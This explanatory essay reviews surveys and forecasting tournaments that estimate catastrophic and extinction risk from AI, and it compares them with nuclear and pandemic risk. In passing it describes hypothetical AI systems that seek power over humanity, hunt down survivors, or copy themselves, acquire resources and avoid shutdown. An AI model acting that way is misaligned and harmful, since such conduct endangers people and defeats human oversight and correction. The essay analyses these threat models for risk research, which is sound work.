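In 2020, Beard and colleagues named AI as a prime candidate for the Delphi technique. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts gave their first estimates in September 2025. In October and November, they saw histograms of the group's answers, read each other's anonymous reasons and could revise their estimates. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

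The study covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilizational-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. Other studies define a global catastrophe as far larger than a $100 billion loss. Experts made these estimates twice, first assuming no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

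Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With the pragmatic measures, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
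| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

The intervals show how much the average might have differed if Saeri and colleagues had recruited a different sample of similar experts. They do not show the range of the experts' answers, which diverged most on how likely catastrophic harm was. They also do not account for the possibility that experts of this kind are all wrong in the same direction.

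The estimates may be too high for several reasons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 raters for each one, and people often specialise in a danger because they consider it serious. Some also volunteered through a public form. Finally, Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can raise considerably. On the broadest AI Impacts question, for example, the mean was more than three times the median.

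Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track record, and warn that the figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They chose 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, but they argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That argument depends on the experts' beliefs being at least roughly accurate.

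The 24 probabilities also cannot be combined into a total. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if the risks were independent, but only 10% if all 18 described the same disaster. The real categories overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they caution readers against inferring that it is high.

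### Six steps to a catastrophe

A survey respondent can give a figure without explaining how AI would cause the harm. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes in detail one way it could happen. Carlsmith argues that AI systems with badly chosen goals would have reasons to seek power over people, because power is useful for almost any goal. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises, and Carlsmith compares their medians from May 2023 with his own figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

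| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
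| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The table shows where the two sides disagree better than two totals could. The product of the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises is 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith, but for the last three it is 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They differ most over whether trillion-dollar damage would lead to a permanent loss of human control, so evidence about how well people contain failing AI systems would be more relevant to the dispute than evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive. The last premise, that humanity's loss of power would destroy its long-term potential, is largely a question of ethics, as Carlsmith says, so a good forecasting record doesn't make someone an authority on it.

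The product is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. It would be 12% if each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, and 1.8% if each were ten points lower. Few people can judge to within ten points how likely it is that there will be incentives to build a future technology. Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable" and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

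Multiplying the probabilities can also make the result too low, which critics call the multi-stage fallacy. To estimate the fifth premise properly, forecasters have to imagine a world where powerful AI exists, safe versions are much harder to build, and unsafe ones have already done over a trillion dollars of damage. If they picture a world more like the present, their estimate will probably be too low. People may also avoid probabilities close to 100%, even for steps that would be almost certain once the earlier ones had happened. Over six steps, using 90% for each instead of 98% lowers the product from 89% to 53%.

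The superforecasters' answers may contain some of this bias. Their direct estimate of the whole path was 1%, five times the product of their medians. But multiplying medians can mislead, as in the earlier example with three experts, so the gap does not prove that they reasoned badly. Some of their other answers are also hard to reconcile. They gave an 80% chance that the systems in the first premise would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, by then. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith doubts that they differ enough to explain a gap this large.

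The choice of steps matters as much as the numbers. An analyst could instead list what has to go right. Suppose a good outcome requires developers to find a way to control powerful AI, every major developer to use it, governments to enforce its use, nobody to steal an uncontrolled system, and the method to keep working as AI improves. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of a good outcome would be only 33%. Listing the steps to either outcome tends to make that outcome look unlikely. Carlsmith's steps also cover only one type of catastrophe, so even a perfect estimate would leave out others, such as a war fought with AI weapons.

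### From test scores to risk

Engineers have long combined steps like these with measurements. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 split nuclear accidents into component failures and human errors, many of which engineers could observe. AI developers get similar measurements from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that test what a system can do. But Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, stress that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. A full model also needs scenarios that trace how the AI system could lead to harm, and estimates of each scenario's likelihood and severity.

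In cybersecurity, a standard model of this kind is Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which multiplies the frequency of attacks by the chance that an attack succeeds and the loss from each success. Suppose an industry faces 200 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attacks and raised the success rate to 3%, the expected loss would be $60 million a year.

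A benchmark of hacking tasks could inform the success rate, but experts still have to estimate how many criminals would use the AI system, which targets they would choose and how defenders would respond. Estimating the success rate from the benchmark also takes judgement, because a real company's network differs from a test. Similarly, in Active Site's laboratory trial, AI gave novices no clear advantage despite its high score on a virology test.

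Experts who can make that judgement are hard to find, because they need to know both the field where the harm would happen and what AI can do there. Virologists forecast that trial poorly, which suggests that knowing the laboratory work is not enough.

Steps in an attack can also depend on one another. If an attack has five steps and each independently succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the same skill decides every step, so that an attacker who can do one can do them all, it succeeds 50% of the time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two leading approaches. One estimates risk scenario by scenario. The other uses Bayesian networks, which can represent such links and let the analyst update the estimate when new test results arrive. But each link needs its own conditional probability, and experts find these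 hard to supply.

Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop with 22 experts, and do not offer a complete model for any risk. They report that the European Union's code of practice for AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, although researchers have not agreed on what that is. One method they describe gives bands of risk instead of exact probabilities and records the assumptions behind them. Because so many inputs are guesses, this seems less misleading than a precise figure.

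Jackson and colleagues' main reservation about classical risk models is that they assume analysts can identify in advance how a system might fail. Barrett and colleagues could draw a fault tree for mistaken nuclear war because the American warning system has documented stages. A general-purpose AI system has no comparable stages, and its users keep finding new uses for it. Its developers have no blueprint to consult either, because training produces its internal structure by adjusting billions of numbers to fit data.

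### Events nobody has imagined

Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where people can name an event but cannot measure its probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that AI poses a further difficulty because nobody can list all the possible events. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. By contrast, doctors testing a new drug know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. Climate scientists likewise know to measure temperature and sea level.

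An incomplete list affects any estimate that adds up scenarios, because

P(catastrophe) = P(a listed scenario) + P(anything else)

If the listed scenarios have a combined probability of 2% and unlisted scenarios add between 0% and 5%, the total is between 2% and 7%. More research on the listed scenarios would not narrow that range. Tonn and Stiefel considered a method in which an assessor imagines scenarios until none are left. It has the same weakness, because the assessor can fail to think of some dangers.

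Carpenter and colleagues propose to fix this by deliberately lengthening the list. One group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. The organisers publish the results and repeat the process with new stories. A US terrorism insurance programme already does part of this. It once asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, although nothing like that had ever happened.

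The method looks better suited to estimating damage than probability. Underwriters can use the street corner and the wind direction to work out which buildings would be contaminated. But every added detail makes the exact story less likely, and the chance of a bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero. Underwriters would need to estimate the chance of all similar attacks instead, and the story doesn't define which attacks count as similar. They also can't put numbers on events that nobody has thought of, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove the deepest ambiguity.

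Carpenter and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that probability loses much of its meaning if the list is incomplete. A forecaster can divide the future into two outcomes, one in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity and one in which it does not, without listing every way AI could do so. On de Finetti's definition, the forecaster's price for a bet on the first outcome is a meaningful probability, however poor the reasons behind it. Broad survey questions therefore have one advantage over models, because respondents can allow for dangers they cannot describe, although nobody can tell from a survey median how much they allowed.

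Every kind of risk includes events that nobody has listed. Humanity's long survival limits how large the unknown natural risks can be, but it sets no such limit for AI.

### Changing technology and the response to forecasts

Astronomers can observe an asteroid that might hit the Earth in 2032, but the AI systems that might cause a catastrophe in 2050 do not exist yet, and tests of present systems may provide little evidence about them. Expectations about when they will arrive can also change quickly. Grace and colleagues note that between 2023 and 2025, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved from 2039 to 2031. Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period as a compromise, short enough for experts to use current trends but long enough for a large jump in what AI can do.

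Estimates of AI risk can also change the risk itself, depending on how people respond to them. If experts put the risk at 20% and governments take strict measures as a result, the risk may fall to 5%. The first estimate could still have been right for a world without those measures, but nobody could observe that world. Nuclear forecasts have the same problem.

AI researchers have begun to fix such conditions in advance, as climate scientists do, but their conditions are less precise than a warming of 5°C. Saeri and colleagues described their pragmatic measures in a single sentence because they feared that details would anchor the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. Part of the drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore depends on what each expert thought governments would consider pragmatic.

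Policy can also change soon after a forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not count under the question's rules because Anthropic had already released both models.

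## When one panel judges every risk

A survey on nuclear war and a survey on AI differ in their participants, definitions and dates as well as in the risk they cover. Asking the same people about every risk removes most of these differences. The largest attempt to do this is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. It is the source of the 0.38% median for extinction through AI and of the yearly pandemic rates in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. That paper treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" on biological catastrophes but doesn't claim that they are correct.

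### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general, and the rest specialised in biological risk, nuclear weapons or climate. Everyone had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

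Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains the four stages in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams, and everyone could revise their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams of superforecasters and experts. In the last stage, the teams saw each other's forecasts and could revise once more. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words.

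For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which people predicted how the other experts and superforecasters would answer. They also gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast well.

Participants answered the questions about pathogens separately from those about other risks, in surveys before and after the tournament, with no debate and no written reasons. This was because the funders worried that openly discussing how a pathogen could kill billions might inspire someone to try it.

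The table gives median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and two companion pieces, Rose Hadshar's on AI and Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* It also includes the figures for natural causes that Karger discusses.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
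| Extinction, AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction, nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction, engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Extinction, natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 6 |
| Extinction, other natural causes | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 1 |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Catastrophe, AI | 12% | 2.1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe, engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 4 |
| Catastrophe, natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.9 |

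The experts' figures for AI, nuclear war and pathogens each come only from specialists in that risk, so the superforecasters' column is the only one in which the same group judged every risk.

### Where the two groups disagreed

The institute describes experts and superforecasters as furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and most similar on nuclear war. For extinction, the gap is 2.6 points for AI and 0.5 points for nuclear war. But the ratios between the two groups' estimates are almost the same, 7.9 for AI and 7.4 for nuclear war, so the gap in points is smaller for nuclear war mostly because both groups thought nuclear extinction less likely. Both groups also put the risk from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear war, so they hardly disagreed about how the two risks compare, even though they disagreed about how large each one is.

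By ratio, the widest disagreement is over engineered pathogens, where the experts' median of 1% is a hundred times the superforecasters'. The 1% seems too unreliable to support much, because only seven biological-risk experts answered the survey after the tournament, down from fourteen before it. It also fits poorly with their other forecasts. When asked how many times a biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, the experts gave a median of zero both for attacks by states and for attacks by anyone else, while the superforecasters gave small positive numbers for both. Williams suggests that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen, or that they did not connect their overall estimate with their estimates for particular routes.

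The two groups agreed almost exactly on the risk from natural causes other than disease, such as asteroids and solar flares. Karger takes this as evidence that experts do not simply exaggerate every small probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* goes further, arguing that the groups gave similar answers wherever there was clear historical data and disagreed only about unprecedented events.

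Forecasters did not always agree, even when they had a record of past events. For natural epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, most teams started from a historical rate of about 0.3% a year, which implies a chance of a little over 20% by 2100. The experts' median estimate was 8% and the superforecasters' was 4%. Both groups cut the historical rate by more than half, mainly because of modern medicine, but how far to cut it was a matter of judgement, and they disagreed.

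The groups also disagreed less about what AI will be able to do than about what will follow. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures are lower than those in the table because not everyone answered.) Under this shared assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

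### How the ranking depends on the date and the threshold

Superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction by 2050 and by 2100, but below it as a cause of extinction by 2030 and as a cause of smaller disasters.

| Superforecasters' medians | AI | Nuclear war | Natural causes other than disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.0004% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.0014% |
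| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.0043% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 4% | 0.05% |

The natural risk stays almost constant at about one chance in two million a year, as expected for asteroid impacts. The AI column implies a yearly risk several hundred times higher after 2050 than before 2030, so nearly all of the 0.38% depends on systems that did not exist when the forecasters made the estimate.

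The threshold matters because the forecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was very unlikely to cause human extinction. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. These ratios only roughly indicate the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, because a ratio of medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual ratios. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the two risks differ because people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI system could deliberately hunt for survivors. Some of the tournament's teams argued instead that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in remote places. Neither side had any data on the step from catastrophe to extinction.

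The tournament also allows a fairer comparison between AI and natural disasters. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is nearly four thousand times the risk implied by the measured rate of impacts by 10 km asteroids. It is about 90 times their median for all natural causes other than disease, which is 0.0043%. The second ratio is smaller partly because it covers more kinds of disaster. If supereruptions happen every 15,000 years on average, for example, the chance of one by 2100 is about 0.5%, and if one in 120 killed everyone, that alone would account for the 0.0043%. The 0.0043% is also a judgement, like the figure for AI, so it can include whatever else the forecasters think might happen.

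Even the lower ratio depends on how one pools the answers. If everyone's forecasts are converted to yearly rates and zeros are left out, the median for extinction from AI is about 200 times the median for natural causes. The mean for AI is only 14 times the mean for natural causes, because a few participants gave natural causes very high probabilities.

The superforecasters' medians for extinction through AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural causes sum to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. For catastrophes, the corresponding sum is 8%, close to the total of 9%. Participants estimated the total separately, and sums of medians can mislead, but the gap for extinction may also include dangers the forecasters could not name. If so, they considered such dangers about as likely to end humanity as all the named ones combined.

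### Why few people changed their minds

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks. Few people know enough about all three to have separate reasons for each, so some of this correlation probably reflects a general outlook, such as a belief that civilization is fragile or that governments respond badly to danger. The correlation also means that one person's estimates are not independent evidence. Someone who thinks civilization is fragile will give higher estimates for all three risks, which changes the estimates themselves far more than the ratios between them.

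The tournament was designed to bring the two groups closer together, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months, despite prizes for persuasion. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if people look for support for their existing beliefs when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. Consistent with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everybody else was.

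Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He also wrote that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. Others recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. These complaints make the failure to converge weaker evidence of deep disagreement. But when the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most did not want to change their answers.

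Reciprocal scoring does not settle which group to trust. The superforecasters scored better, and within both groups the people with the best scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction through AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. But superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. The superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. Short-range accuracy does not settle the question either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between it and beliefs about existential risk.

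### Who took part

The experts were not a random sample of their professions. The organisers approached academic departments, research laboratories and groups that work on existential risk, and they advertised on blogs and Twitter. People who already believed that extinction was a serious possibility also had more reason to spend months forecasting it. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger.

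Dropouts may have distorted the sample further, since 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so to arguments that the world might end. Nobody has tested this, and several participants said they lost interest because the work took far longer than they had expected.

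The institute's 2026 survey, which used a different panel but the same definition of catastrophe, suggests that the choice of experts matters. Its median estimates of the risk by 2100 were 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both are below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without assuming rapid progress, even though AI had advanced enormously in between. The change in panel is a likely explanation, although people may also have become less worried as AI systems grew familiar.

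Participants also saw earlier estimates before answering. The background material for the AI question listed seven, four of which were exactly 5%, and experts may have been reluctant to stray far from that number. The question's wording can matter even more, at least for the public, whose estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when they were asked for odds instead of percentages.

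None of this shows up in the published confidence intervals. For total extinction risk by 2100, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval is only about twice the lower end. Like the intervals in the Delphi study of AI risks, it reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of sample, not how unsure each forecaster was. A median can be stable even when the answers vary widely, especially if many people round to the same number. Among all participants who gave AI extinction a probability above zero, the 95th-percentile estimate was several hundred thousand times the 5th-percentile estimate.

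### Two earlier rankings

Two earlier sets of estimates also covered several risks at once. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people attending a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. In 2020 Toby Ord, a philosopher who also worked on the study of humanity's long survival record, published a table of his estimates in his book *The Precipice*. Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120. He considered a broader outcome over a longer period than the others did, so his numbers should be somewhat higher even if he agreed with them.

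| Source | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Tournament experts | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.012% | 0.074% |

Hadshar and Williams cite the 2008 survey's figures as 5% for extinction through AI and about 2% for extinction through pathogens. The risk from AI is between two and three times the risk from pathogens in that survey, in Ord's estimates and in those of the tournament's experts. The superforecasters put it at about 30 times. The three sources for the lower ratio overlap, so their agreement is weaker support for it than it might seem. Many of the tournament's experts came from the same small field as the earlier authors and probably knew their figures.

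All these sources put AI first, but they disagree about second place. Ord thought pathogens 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war six times as dangerous as pathogens. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is only about a third higher than theirs, so almost all of the reversal comes from the estimates for pathogens. The specialists' own medians put biological risk above nuclear war, although Williams writes that every group in the tournament ranked it below. One of those medians comes from seven people and the other from about a dozen, so a different panel could easily change the order.

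Ord considers nuclear war 10 times as dangerous as natural causes, and the superforecasters consider it 17 times as dangerous. They differ much more on AI, which Ord considers 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war and the superforecasters only 5 times. Hadshar says they agree that both ratios are about ten, which is fair for nuclear war and natural causes but wrong for AI and nuclear war.

In the conference survey, the median estimate was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for AI causing extinction. Taken literally, this would mean that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would almost certainly kill everyone else. Participants may have believed that, or they may have written the same round number twice. Karger recalls finding one conference survey in which people had written down their forecasts very quickly.

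### Skeptics and the concerned

The institute tried again to resolve the disagreement about AI in a follow-up published in 2024. It brought together 22 people from the two extremes, the "concerned" and "skeptic" groups that Lohn cites. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the gap does not measure how divided forecasters or AI researchers are in general.

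Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. The organisers wanted to know which of four explanations fitted the disagreement best:

- The two sides had not engaged properly with each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen in the next few years.
- They expected different things to happen in the long run.
- They had different views of the world that went well beyond AI.

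Karger says the first explanation failed because people came to understand the other side's arguments and still did not change their views much. He concedes that readers may judge the quality of the debate differently. He was more disappointed that the second explanation failed, because if it had been right, events by 2030 could have settled the disagreement. The organisers looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. Answering even the best one would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 25.

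One crux was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI systems, would find by 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely the answers are. If x is the skeptics' estimate after no such finding, then

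0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x

which makes x about 0.09%. The skeptics therefore expected to reach 2030 with almost the same opinion. If the finding did come, it would multiply their estimate by ten and still leave them far below the other group. The concerned group named the same crux, and another of theirs was a war between major powers lasting at least a year, perhaps because governments at war would rush to build more powerful AI.

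The two sides agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. They may have pictured different systems, though, and one that just meets this definition would be much less dangerous than one that far exceeds it. Their estimates for the next thousand years were also close. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. "Very bad" outcomes included extinction, as well as a fall of at least half in the human population together with a large drop in wellbeing.

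If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, a little over two percentage points would fall before 2100, but their estimate for that period was 0.1%. Some of the difference comes from the broader definition, but Rodriguez and Harris's interview supports the reading that the skeptics mainly expected the danger to come later. The concerned group expected more than half of its total risk to fall in this century. Comparing only the estimates for 2100 makes the two groups' views look like opposites, although part of their disagreement is about timing.

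Karger thinks the evidence favours the third and fourth explanations. The fourth matches the tournament, where people who worried about AI also worried about other risks. Both explanations suggest it will be hard to learn soon which side is right, because a belief about how well institutions cope with danger is hard to refute with a single event, and a forecast for the next century cannot be proved wrong by 2030.

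## How wording, scale and thresholds change the number

Everyone in the 2022 tournament answered the same questions on the same scale, but separate studies rarely share both. An experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the tournament suggests that the way a question is asked can affect estimates more than the choice of respondents.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute asked 912 college graduates about the same extinction risks. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction through AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the result at first made him wonder whether the institute had learned anything by recruiting specialists.

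The institute then asked the same people to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them a list of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction through AI, to 1 in 30 million. Both changes were far larger than the 250-fold gap between the concerned and skeptic groups, which were chosen for their extreme views.

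Either the new scale or the examples could have caused the drop. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so someone who considers extinction very unlikely may write a small whole number. On a "1 in X" scale, it is easy to write "1 in a million". Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction, then put the chance at about 15%.

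The examples may have worked as anchors, like the 8 million in O'Hagan's census question. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger can't tell whether they were badly calibrated or only wanted to say that the risk was very low. Alternatively, people who see the odds of a lightning death before answering the same question again may conclude that their first answer was too high.

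In experiments on everyday hazards, people's estimates depended strongly on whether they answered as "1 in X" or "X in 100,000". Showing them comparison risks reduced gross overestimates of rare events but did not remove the difference between the two scales.

But a lower answer is not necessarily a better one. The long-run chance of an impact by a 10 km asteroid over the same period is about 1 in 1.3 million, more than ten times the public's second estimate for extinction from any cause. Astronomers have ruled out impacts by most of the large asteroids over that period, but the public's estimate also has to cover war, pandemics and every other cause. Most respondents probably had no considered probability in mind, so neither format could elicit one.

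Grace and colleagues discuss the experiment as a warning about their own survey, but suggest that AI researchers might be less affected because of their quantitative training. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates, and infer that further examples probably wouldn't lower the estimates radically. The inference is weak, because people who follow the debate have mostly seen the risk quoted in percentages. Even a small effect could change how experts compare with superforecasters. If a "1 in X" question lowered the AI experts' median only tenfold, it would fall from 3% to 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

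When Karger was interviewed in 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, and no such test seems to have appeared since. A good test would randomly assign experts to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without examples, and question each person only once. It could include rare events with known frequencies, such as an American dying from a bee or wasp sting, to show which format produces the most accurate answers. The institute had already started a similar study with the public. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats improve forecasts of rare events, but Karger stressed that he did not yet know which worked best.

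### How readers perceive the same risk

The format of an estimate also affects people who read it. *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study in which more people said they would cancel a trip when the chance of infection was given as "1 in 13" than when it was given as "10 in 130". To test the effect with real money, Pighin and colleagues gave people £1 and let them choose between losing 5 pence for certain and entering a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. Fewer people chose the lottery when the chance was written as "1 in 20" than when it was written as "5 in 100". The effect persisted when the certain loss was 6 pence but disappeared at 7 pence.

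This fits the direction of the public experiment, because if "1 in 20" feels more likely than "5 in 100", people will choose a smaller probability on the "1 in X" scale to express a faint worry. But the effect disappears when the alternative gets 2 pence worse, so it is far too small to explain a 750,000-fold drop.

Other research points the opposite way. When people can win by drawing a red jelly bean, they tend to prefer a tray with 30 red beans out of 100 to one with 3 out of 10, apparently because 30 is more than 3. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) accordingly says that risks seem smaller when they are given as frequencies with smaller numerators. Pighin and colleagues write that researchers have not established when each effect prevails.

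Advice on how to present a risk is less disputed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving a risk in several formats, and suggests frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. For example, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is about 1 in 263 and the skeptics' 0.1% is 1 in 1,000. A hurried reader could think the second risk is larger because 1,000 is the larger number. Writing them as "3.8 in 1,000" and "1 in 1,000" makes that mistake less likely.

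The tournament's debate also seems to have worked better if disagreement is measured as a difference rather than a ratio. At the start, the median estimate of the probability of extinction through AI was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the gap had fallen by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio had fallen only from twelve to eight. The difference is more useful for calculating expected deaths, which are proportional to the probability, while the ratio better shows how differently the two groups judge the evidence.

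### Small changes to a question

The best evidence on how wording affects experts' estimates comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of three questions about extinction. Respondents also answered a more general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table compares the answers.

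| Outcome | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment through AI | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
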